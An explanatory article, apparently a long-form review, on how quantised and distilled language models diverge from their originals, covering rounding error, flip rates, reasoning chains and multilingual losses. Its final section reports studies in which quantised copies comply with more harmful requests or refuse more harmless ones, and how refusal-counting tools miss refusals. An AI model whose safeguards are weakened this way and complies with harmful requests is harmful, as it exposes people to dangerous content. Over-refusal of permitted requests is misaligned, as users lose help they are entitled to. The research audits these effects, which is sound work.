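# How quantised and distilled AI models differ from their originals, and how the differences are detected

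## What quantisation and distillation do, and what counts as the same behaviour

Quantisation and distillation are the two main ways to make an AI model that needs less memory or computation than the original. Quantisation keeps the network and stores its numbers in fewer bits. Distillation trains a second network, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of the first. Pruning deletes weights or whole neurons that contribute little to the result. A "compressed model" is one made by any of these three methods.

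The main reason to compress a language model is to save memory. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. At 16 bits each, they take up 350 GB, but a B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, holds only 192 GB (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023, *AWQ*). At 4 bits each, they would fit in about 90 GB.

People usually judge whether a compressed model is as good as its original by its benchmark score, the share of a standard set of questions it answers correctly. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) object to this practice in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* because the score can stay the same while individual answers change.

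### From text to a choice of token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σⱼ e^z(j)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary holds only two tokens, "Canberra" and "Sydney". Scores of 1.4 and 0 give them probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20. The software that runs the model then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Sydney" comes up about one time in five. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and a temperature of zero normally means greedy decoding. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the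 next one.

Greedy decoding hides much of the change that compression causes. If compression lowers the score of "Canberra" from 1.4 to 0.4, the probabilities become roughly 0.60 and 0.40, but the answer is still "Canberra". The top margin, which is the gap in probability between the first choice and the second, protects the answer. When this margin is small, a tiny change in the scores can swap the two choices. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one swap early in a long answer can change the rest of it.

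### Quantisation

Developers commonly release a model with its weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. That version is the original model from which others make quantised copies. Quantisation replaces each weight with a small integer and keeps, for each group of neighbouring weights, one scale that turns the integers back into approximate weights. The plainest method is round-to-nearest, which Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, write as

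q = clip(round(w / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

ŵ = s × (q − z)

Here w is the original weight, b the number of bits, s the scale (the distance between neighbouring grid points), and z the integer that stands for zero. The file stores q, and the model computes with ŵ. The clip operation moves any integer outside the grid to the nearest end. Eight bits give a grid of 256 points, and four bits give 16.

Many formats drop z and centre the grid on zero. In *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026), for example, the scale is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, which is 7 at four bits. Take an invented group of four weights whose largest is 0.70. The scale is 0.1. If a fifth weight of 2.1 joins the group, the scale has to grow to 0.3, and the other four suffer for it:

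| Original weight | Integer at scale 0.1 | Restored weight | Integer at scale 0.3 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.60 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

Rounding error arises because weights share a scale. A weight with its own scale would be recovered exactly, as *Variable Bit-width Quantization* notes, but storing all those scales would use up the memory that rounding saved. Formats therefore use one scale for each group of weights, often 32, 64 or 128. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is one reason "4-bit" files are somewhat larger than the name suggests. With eight bits, the grid steps for the four weights above would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.0055. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the general rule that each extra bit cuts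 the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter.

Quantisation can reduce the number of bits used for activations and the KV cache as well as for weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for a particular input. The KV cache stores some of these numbers for all the earlier text, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and according to *GPU-Accelerated INT8 Quantization for KV Cache Compression in Large Language Models* (2026), it can reach tens of gigabytes in long conversations, sometimes more than the weights. A shorthand used, for instance, in *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025) gives the number of bits for each. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W4A8KV4 means 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 4-bit KV cache.

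*RTP-LLM* (2026) describes Alibaba's engine for running models, which mostly quantises only the weights and rounds the cache separately during generation. Cache precision is therefore largely a software setting, so two people with the same model file may be running slightly different models. The effects of rounding the weights and the cache may also add up. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports a test of an 8-bit cache on a 16-bit model with 27 billion weights and on a copy with 4-bit weights and activations. Task scores for both stayed within the normal variation between runs. On long texts, perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the words of real text, rose by 0.13 for the 16-bit model and by 0.41 for the 4-bit copy. Better-chosen scales removed most of the copy's extra increase.

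Four names turn up constantly, and they are not names for the same kind of thing:

- GPTQ is a method for rounding weights. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, who introduced it in *GPTQ* (2022), round the weights of a layer in turn and adjust those still unrounded to compensate for the error so far.
- AWQ is a method too. Lin and colleagues enlarge the weights that meet the largest activations before rounding, and shrink the matching inputs by the same factor, so that the weights that matter most lose the least.
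- GGUF is a file format. It belongs to llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, and can hold weights at many different precisions.
- FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point number. Its grid points lie close together near zero and further apart for large values, where an integer grid has even spacing.

GPTQ and AWQ run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and try to keep each layer's output close to the original. This is meant to preserve the whole model's behaviour, but it does not always do so. Zhao and colleagues made 560 single-layer changes to a small Llama model quantised to 3 bits with AWQ. Each change brought the layer's output on the calibration data closer to the original, but 413 of them worsened the model's perplexity on fresh text.

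### Distillation

Unlike a quantised copy, which gets its weights from the original, a distilled student has its own weights and resembles its teacher only as far as training has made it. The three common ways to train a student differ in what information from the teacher they use.

In the oldest, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. For each stretch of text, training pushes the student to spread its probability over the next token as the teacher does. If the teacher puts 0.80 on "Canberra" and 0.20 on "Sydney", the student learns both numbers, including the fact that "Sydney" is a tempting mistake. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that the usual training loss here equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the two models. This is also a standard measure for comparing any compressed model with its source.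 For a distribution P and another distribution Q over the same tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

With P = (0.80, 0.20) for the teacher and Q = (0.60, 0.40) for the student, the sum is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40), or 0.2301 − 0.1386 = 0.0915. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Exchanging P and Q changes the result to about 0.105, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Forward KL, which starts from the teacher, penalises a student most for giving too little probability to tokens that the teacher gives high probability, while reverse KL, which starts from the student, penalises it most for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability.

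A student can also learn from text written by the teacher, treating each token as the right answer. This needs no access to the teacher's probabilities, so it works with a model that its owner offers only as an online service. One written answer carries less information than a full set of probabilities, but over many samples the training aims at the same target, as *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains. The company trained an 8-billion-weight model on a 32-billion-weight model's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the smaller model reached 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

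In both arrangements, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice in continuing after a mistake the teacher would never make. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. The experiment used reverse KL for the scoring, and about 150 further steps of this training took the same student from 60% to 70%.

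### Five meanings of "the same"

Fidelity is the degree to which a compressed model reproduces the outputs of its original or teacher, including its mistakes. How much fidelity counts as "the same" behaviour is a matter of choice. People who compare models use at least five standards, listed here roughly from strictest to loosest.

The strictest standard is bit-for-bit identical output, and even a single model can fail it when given the same prompt twice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the total, and a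 server changes that order with the number of requests it is handling at once. Software that fixed the order made all 1,000 texts identical but ran more slowly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) swapped one component of the serving software for another that does the same calculation, and the text changed on more than half of a set of mathematics prompts. Such differences, between runs of one model on different hardware or software, form the noise floor. If a compressed model differs from its original by no more than this, the difference is not evidence that compression had an effect.

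The next standard allows the outputs to differ, but by no more than a stated amount ε on any input in a stated region. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, write it as |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for all x, where f is the original network and f′ the compressed one. A single counterexample refutes the claim, but establishing it takes a proof because it covers inputs that nobody has tried.

Someone who sees only the model's answer may care only about which answer ranks first. By this standard, two models behave the same if they rank the same answer first on every input in question, even if their probabilities differ. If no probability changes by more than ε, the top answer stays the same wherever the original model's two highest probabilities differ by more than 2ε. Elsewhere it may change, even if ε is small.

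In practice, two models have similar probabilities if the average KL divergence between them is low over a sample of text. This standard is looser than requiring the same top answer in that an average tolerates exceptions, but it also detects changes in probability that don't affect the top answer. For example, a shift from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.60, 0.40) keeps the same top answer despite a divergence of 0.0915, while the divergence is only 0.0008 for a shift from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), which reverses it. Which standard counts as stricter is therefore largely a matter of convention, and a careful comparison would report both.

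The same score is the weakest standard and by far the most common. Imagine a test of 100 questions on which the original model gets 80 right, and three quantised copies that each get 80 right as well:

| | Both right | Only the original right | Only the copy right | Both wrong | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Copy B | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10% |
| Copy C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40% |

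A flip is a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip. The net change, the difference between the two scores, is zero in every row because the flips in one direction cancel those in the other. Copy C is the extreme case, since the original and the copy each get only 20 questions wrong, so at most 40 can flip. Even Copy A may not be faithful, because it could give different wrong answers from the original on the 20 questions that both get wrong. Dutta and colleagues don't count such cases as flips, and still found flip rates above 5% among real copies whose scores had barely changed.

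They also distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, such as flips and KL divergence, which measure how much it differs from another model. They argue that distance is the better test for a quantised copy, because the copy is meant as a "drop-in replacement". The case is less clear for distillation, because nobody expects a small student to match a large teacher everywhere, and some of the teacher's habits may be worth losing. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that developers should name the abilities that matter for the intended use, such as knowing when not to answer, and check those directly, since an equal score on the main benchmark does not imply that the student has kept them.

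### Who relies on the copies being equivalent

Developers assume that evaluation results carry over when they test the original model but ship a 4-bit copy to save money, or test a teacher model for safety but deploy its student. Wang observes that distilled models increasingly replace larger systems in this way.

Users who download a model to run at home make the same assumption, often without knowing it. Kurt writes that most llama.cpp deployments use quantised files, and that the formats developed more through volunteers' discussions and third-party conversions than through formal evaluation. The person who made the quantised copy may have no connection with the company that built and tested the model.

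Verma points out that two copies of a model marked "INT4" (4-bit integers) can differ in the rounding method, the group size, the calibration data and the layers left at full precision, and advises testing the exact file that will be used. Even Verma's own notes on one 4-bit copy of Qwen3-14B do not record its exact revision or calibration data.

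## How rounding the weights changes a model's answers

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a grid step. A model's score for an answer is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, and its choice between two answers depends on which score is higher. When the two scores are close, the rounding errors can outweigh the difference between them and change the model's choice.

In this invented example, a model scores two options, A and B, from four inputs that all equal 1, so each score is the sum of four weights. The largest weight is 0.70, so the 4-bit scale is 0.1.

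| Option | Original weights | Score | Rounded weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, −0.31, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70, −0.22, 0.06, −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.70, −0.20, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.60 |

Rounding moves no weight by more than 0.04, but it changes the answer from A to B. The errors lower A's score by 0.05 and raise B's by 0.07, a combined shift of 0.12, while A's original lead was only 0.02. The original model gave A a probability of about 0.505 and B about 0.495, a top margin of 0.01. With 8-bit weights, A would score 0.551 and B 0.529, so the answer would still be A.

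The errors in the weights are the same for every question, but their effect depends on the inputs. If the second input were −1, A would lead by 1.17 to 0.97 before rounding and by 1.10 to 1.00 after it, so the answer would stay the same. Over many questions, the effect therefore looks like random noise, although the rounding is not random. The effect also doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so in the first example the copy loses a mark if A is right and gains one if B is right.

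### Flips behind a steady score

Dutta and colleagues introduced the flip as a measure of these changes. They gave seven tests to five chat models (three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Yi) and repeated the tests on copies made with up to six quantisation schemes. Most scores moved by less than one point and few by more than two, but flip rates reached 13.6%. The table gives their results for two of the models on MMLU, a test of academic subjects with four options per question. Bitsandbytes is a widely used quantisation library, and the SmoothQuant method rounds activations as well as weights.

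| Quantisation | Llama2-7b: net change | Flip rate | Llama2-70b: net change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| Bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62% | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| Bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65% | −0.78 | 5.65% |

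An 8-bit scheme has the highest flip rate, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to how closely a copy matches the original. That copy's score also fell by 2.36 points, which a careful reader might have noticed. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of the same model is a better example of hidden change, because more than 8% of its answers flipped while its score changed by only about half a point.

Flips were more common when the model had to write out its working. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of the Llama2-70b chat model scored 0.9 points higher than its original, yet 18.3% of the problems flipped. On TriviaQA, which asks for short facts, 4.7% of the questions flipped for the same copy. Some of these flips are random variation that also occurs between runs of an unchanged model.

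### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Random disturbance should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. MMLU questions have four options, so any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Llama2-70b also started with more right answers than wrong ones, so more of its answers could get worse than could improve.

The top margin explains most of the puzzle. Dutta and colleagues found that Llama2-70b's average margin on MMLU was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

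Out of 1,000 questions, the original gets about 632 right and 368 wrong. The copy changes about 32 of the right answers, which all become wrong, and about 49 of the wrong ones. If those 49 were spread evenly over the three remaining options, about 16 would become right. The published flip rate and net change imply that about 24 did, presumably because the right option was often the original's second choice. In total, 56 answers flip between right and wrong, for a net loss of only 8.

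This balance is approximate, and it depends on the original model getting enough questions wrong for the copy to correct. Under the same scheme, Yi-34b, which starts at 74.9%, lost about 4.5 points from right answers turning wrong and gained 2.9 from wrong answers turning right. If the original scores 95%, the copy can gain at most 5 points, however much its answers differ.

Margins also help explain why easy tests show fewer flips. Across the five models, 4-bit bitsandbytes copies flipped 5.7% to 10.9% of answers on MMLU, but only 3.8% to 6.7% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

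A flip may matter little if the original model barely favoured one answer. Dutta and colleagues accept that the score may be enough when the test closely resembles the intended use, and they describe flips as a warning. Their evidence for heeding it comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. The Llama2-70b chat model scored 7.43 and its 4-bit bitsandbytes copy scored 7.02. For instance, the copy failed to begin a story with the sentence supplied in the prompt. The grades are noisy, since the same 4-bit scheme raised the 13b model's score from 6.52 to 6.81, but all six copies of the 70b model scored below the original.

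### Agreement from eight bits down to two

Flips count the changes. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, count what stays right. Their measure, correctness agreement, is the share of questions that both the original and the copy answer correctly. If the two models score a and b, agreement c can lie anywhere between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two scores. Two models that each score 60% may thus share as few as 20% of the questions or as many as 60%. The flip rate follows directly:

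flip rate = a + b − 2c

The study, from July 2026, covers four models with 3 to 8 billion weights and eight llama.cpp formats, from 8 bits down to 2. In its discussion, agreement deteriorates before accuracy drops sharply. The published figures support this only weakly. On ARC, a set of science questions, the copies of Llama-3.2-3B gave these results:

| Format | Score | Agreement with the original |
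|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K) | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| 3-bit (Q3_K) | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 54.2% | 50.2% |

The two columns fall roughly together, and the other models mostly show the same pattern on ARC. The original Llama model scored 74.1%, so nearly all the loss down to four bits had already appeared at eight. Vicuna-7B's score instead rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at eight bits. Rounding to eight bits is unlikely to have caused such large changes, since rounding further to four bits changed the scores so little. A difference in test set-up between the originals and the copies is a more plausible cause, and it would also lower the agreement figures.

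In the study's clearest case of answers changing while scores stayed equal, both models scored close to chance. Vicuna-7B and its 6-bit copy each scored 52% on Winogrande, a test with two options per question. Agreement was 29.4%, which implies that about 45% of the answers flipped, but two models guessing independently with 52% accuracy would both be right on about 27% of questions. The paper also subtracts its highest agreement figure, 68.2% for Mistral-7B on ARC, from 100% to get a flip rate of 31.8%. That remainder includes questions that both models got wrong, and the formula above gives a flip rate of about 15%.

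Rababah and colleagues also looked at which weights rounding distorts. Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens, uses four sets of weights. The query and key weights determine how strongly each earlier token counts, while the value and output weights carry the information. Between eight and five bits, the distribution of weights hardly changed in any set. At three bits, the query and key weights changed most, and the value and output weights stayed close to the original until they were rounded to two bits.

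This pattern may partly reflect the file format, because it appeared in llama.cpp's K-quantisation formats, which store some weights with more bits than others. The study also did not test whether restoring the query and key weights to full precision would restore the original answers, so the link to the model's behaviour is a correlation.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it gives its final answer, and rounding may change which token it chooses at each step. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, June 2026) reported that heavy quantisation makes these chains longer and lowers accuracy. The worst case was a model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Its 3-bit AWQ copy scored 47.0%, compared with 85.6% for the original,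 and the average chain grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. A 3-bit GPTQ copy scored 71.6% and averaged 6,800 tokens.

They then used GPT-5 to sort the errors by cause, after checking its judgements against human labels. One cause was overthinking, in which the model reached the right answer in its working but failed to give it as its final answer. Overthinking accounted for 19 of the original model's 72 errors and 139 of the 3-bit AWQ copy's 265.

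Lotfi and colleagues measured where the two models differ by giving both the same text at every step and computing the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. Divergence was highest around words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest around mathematical symbols and formatting. It also rose with the original's uncertainty about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This resembles the top-margin result for multiple-choice answers. Rounding noise changes little when the next step of a calculation is obvious, but when several continuations are plausible, it can make the model choose a word that reopens the problem.

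Noise could presumably remove a "Wait" as well as add one, so this does not fully explain why the total goes up. The paper offers it as an intuition about one kind of failure and does not identify the full cause.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that the extra words do harm. The researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of 50 hesitation tokens each time the model chose its next token. For the 3-bit AWQ copy, overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, and the average chain shrank to 12,900 tokens. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect on length or accuracy. The reported accuracy uses the best penalty strength for each copy, so it somewhat overstates the benefit. Even with the penalty, the copy made 194 errors, compared with the original's 72, so needless hesitation accounts for only part of the damage. The penalty also shortened the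 originals' chains by 6% to 10% on average, which suggests that quantisation amplifies an existing tendency.

*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports a similar change in a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at about two bits. Hesitation words rose from 15.5 to 32.2 per 1,000 tokens, and accuracy fell from 67.5% to 50%. The test had only 40 problems, so the fall is a difference of seven problems.

Most people who run a 4-bit copy are unlikely to see longer chains of reasoning. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and found no lengthening with 4-bit weights alone, or with 8-bit weights, activations and cache. Chains grew, mostly in small models, with 3-bit weights or with weights, activations and cache all at four bits. In the 2026 results, chains also stayed close to their original length with 4-bit weights, and even at three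 bits a 14-billion-weight model lost only 4 points on average.

### Damage that depends on language, length and task

An average over English benchmarks can also hide damage to particular uses, and the best-studied example is work in other languages. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested translation between English and 55 languages, measuring quality with an automatic score called COMET. A 2-bit copy of Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points when translating from English into French or Japanese, and 17 into Bengali or Malayalam. At four bits, the largest models they tested rarely lost more than one point. However, an 8-billion-weight Llama model in a 4-bit bitsandbytes format lost 0.3 points when translating from French into English and 9.7 from Malayalam. COMET points are not strictly comparable between languages, but that alone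 is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

Marie and Fujita observed that rounding the weights tended to reduce a model's performance more in languages it was worse at to begin with. Small top margins could explain this, because a model is likely to be less certain in a language it has seen less of. However, their experiments did not measure margins, and other studies make the pattern less clear.

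*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found that in models with fewer than 4 billion weights, 3-bit rounding worsened perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Small corrections trained for each language reversed 70% to 83% of the perplexity increase in languages with non-Latin scripts, but recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy. A correction that restores most of the perplexity may therefore still leave many answers wrong.

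The languages affected also differ between models. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested 4-bit copies of small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models on academic questions in eight languages. The larger Gemma model lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 3.9 in Hindi. The larger Qwen model lost 2.7 points in Arabic and gained slightly in English and Russian. It lost only 2.1 points in Hindi, but the original had scored just 3.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

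Some damage may come from the calibration text, which is usually English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that the language of this text affects quality, more for GPTQ than for AWQ. Marie and Fujita found that calibrating on Bengali instead of English made almost no difference at four bits but helped at two bits.

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, found no such benefit. They quantised Llama 3.3 70B with calibration texts in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, and tested the copies in English and Norwegian. Losses were small even for files about a sixth of the original size, and no difference between calibration texts was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This is reassuring for a large model and a language related to English, but it doesn't fully support the title,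 because the significance tests compared calibration texts and not the losses in Norwegian and English.

Rounding weights to 4 bits can also make a model worse at handling long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, hid facts in long documents and asked models to retrieve them. Across all their tasks, 8-bit copies lost less than one point on average. The 4-bit copies lost more as the text grew, with average drops of up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. The cause may be rounding errors in how a model encodes each token's position, but the researchers did not test this.

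In the same experiments, one model's result was a poor guide to another's. On a retrieval test in 26 languages, a 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points, while a copy of the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B in the same format gained 0.6. Losses were generally larger outside English, but they did not differ consistently between Latin and other scripts. With the bitsandbytes format, losses were larger on average in languages with plenty of text online (14 points) than in those with little (8.4 points).

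Mekala and colleagues also asked the models to write short biographies. The share of responses with no checkable claim rose from 29% in the original Llama model to 52% in the bitsandbytes copy. A user would notice more noncommittal answers, which is a different problem from more mistakes.

Rounding hurts hard tasks most in some comparisons but not others. Liu and colleagues found this pattern among mathematics tests. A 32-billion-weight model with weights, activations and cache all at four bits lost nothing on GSM8K, 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 4.2 points on AIME-120, the hardest of the three. The 4.2-point loss is five problems out of 120, so the order of the losses is more convincing than their exact sizes. The same order recurred in other models.

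The rule does not hold across different kinds of task. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1 to 405 billion weights on 13 datasets. A 4-bit GPTQ copy of the smallest Llama model scored 8.0% on GSM8K, down from the original's 33.4%. It lost only 3.9 points on a much harder mathematics test, but the original had scored just 4.2% on that test. An AWQ copy of the 405-billion-weight model matched its original's 94.8% on GSM8K and scored slightly higher on average over six common benchmarks. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, it scored 47.5%, compared with the original's 76.2%. A 4-bit GPTQ copy of the same model lost only 3.3 points on IFEval.

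## Refusals and other safeguards after quantisation

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as help with violence, but a quantised copy may not decline the same ones. The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether it will be a refusal. If the most likely token at that stage is only slightly more likely than the next, rounding can turn a refusal into compliance, or make the copy refuse something harmless.

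### Audits that disagree

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) examines whether a quantised copy that still writes well can skip a separate safety test. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, including baselines, for six models with up to about 7 billion weights each. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies.

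The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. A rise that large is a sign that the output had changed, so a check for quality changes in either direction would have detected this copy. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B is more worrying, because its refusal rate fell by 21 points while its quality score did not change. By contrast, copies in llama.cpp's popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed their refusal rates by less than 3 points in all six models, according to the language model that judged the replies.

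*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four quantisation methods on two 7-billion-weight chat models and found weaker safeguards with every method. Under the same sampling settings, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 29.8% of harmful requests before quantisation and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ, an increase of 12.6 points. The paper's headline figures show a larger increase, from 0.3% to 42.4%, because the original model was tested under different sampling settings. The other three methods train the model on sample data as well as rounding its weights. Even slight further training can weaken refusals, so rounding may not be the only cause.

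In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave 520 harmful requests to eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. At four bits, the refusal rate fell significantly in four models, by up to 18.5 percentage points, and rose significantly in none. At eight bits, the only significant change was a rise of about 10 percentage points in one model.

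Prasad and Pal (2026) varied quantisation and sampling temperature together in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, standard 4-bit quantisation made little difference to the safety of most models, and temperature had a larger effect.

### How the counting affects the result

Some of the disagreement comes from the way researchers count refusals. Many use a program that searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I can't help". If r is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the program recognises, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone, then

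measured rate = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

Suppose a model and its quantised copy both refuse 60% of requests, and the program that counts refusals never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If it recognises 90% of the original's refusals but only 80% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently, it reports refusal rates of 54% and 48%. The 6-point difference comes entirely from the counting. If the program misses refusals and miscounts other replies at the same rates for both models, and does better than chance, it can understate a real change but cannot show one where none exists or reverse its direction.

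Abbas and colleagues compared a program that looks for refusal phrases with human labels on 90 replies, and the program found only a third of the refusals. It missed some because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which was not in the phrase list, and others because they began after the 200 characters it searched. The sample deliberately included extra cases of both failures, but even without those extra cases the program found only 60% of the refusals.

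With these faults corrected, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points across the eight models at four bits, by the program's count. After adjustment for the human labels, refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. This adjustment assumes the counting errors are similar for originals and copies, which the sample is too small to check. The two annotators also agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

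Averages can hide changes in refusals, as they do in benchmark scores. Across the eight models, the average refusal rate on 250 harmless requests rose only from 18.6% to 19.1% at four bits, but it rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order of the 520 requests, the label changed for 35 replies from an 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B, but for only one from the original. The copy's overall refusal rate stayed 9 to 10 percentage points above the original's in both orders.

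### Two shifts in opposite directions

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (November 2026), Kaya set out to separate real shifts from this kind of instability. The study covers three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each original and its copies answered the same prompts, which allowed a paired test of the differences.

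An 8-bit copy of each model served as a baseline for how much replies change without the model becoming less safe. On 562 harmful requests, at least 65% of each copy's replies were worded differently from the original's, and 3% to 10% switched between harmful and harmless, but the overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Even more replies switched between two runs of the same original with random sampling, 15% to 19% in the two models tested. Kaya therefore judged each 4-bit copy by the net change in its rate of harmful replies and treated the share of replies that switched as background variation.

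One of two tests of the 4-bit copies was a stress test that used the same 562 requests under conditions known to weaken refusals. A language model judged that the copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of replies, compared with 18.0% for the original. By the same model's labels, the copies of the other two models stayed within 5 points of their originals, the equivalence margin Kaya had chosen. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which version had written which. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase was larger by these labels, at 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33).

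The other test used 400 adversarially worded requests under ordinary conditions. This time the Llama-3.2-3B copy's compliance rate was 10.3 percentage points below the original's 45%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not simply become safer. Kaya had not planned that comparison in advance, which makes it weaker evidence. Neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Qwen3-4B shifted significantly in this test.

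Kaya, the only human labeller, agreed with the automatic judge on 78% to 90% of replies, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.60. The judge labelled 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38% harmful, largely because they treated replies cut off at the 128-token limit differently. The Llama result has no human labels, although a second automatic judge found a drop of 7.2 points.

### Testing the rounding error itself

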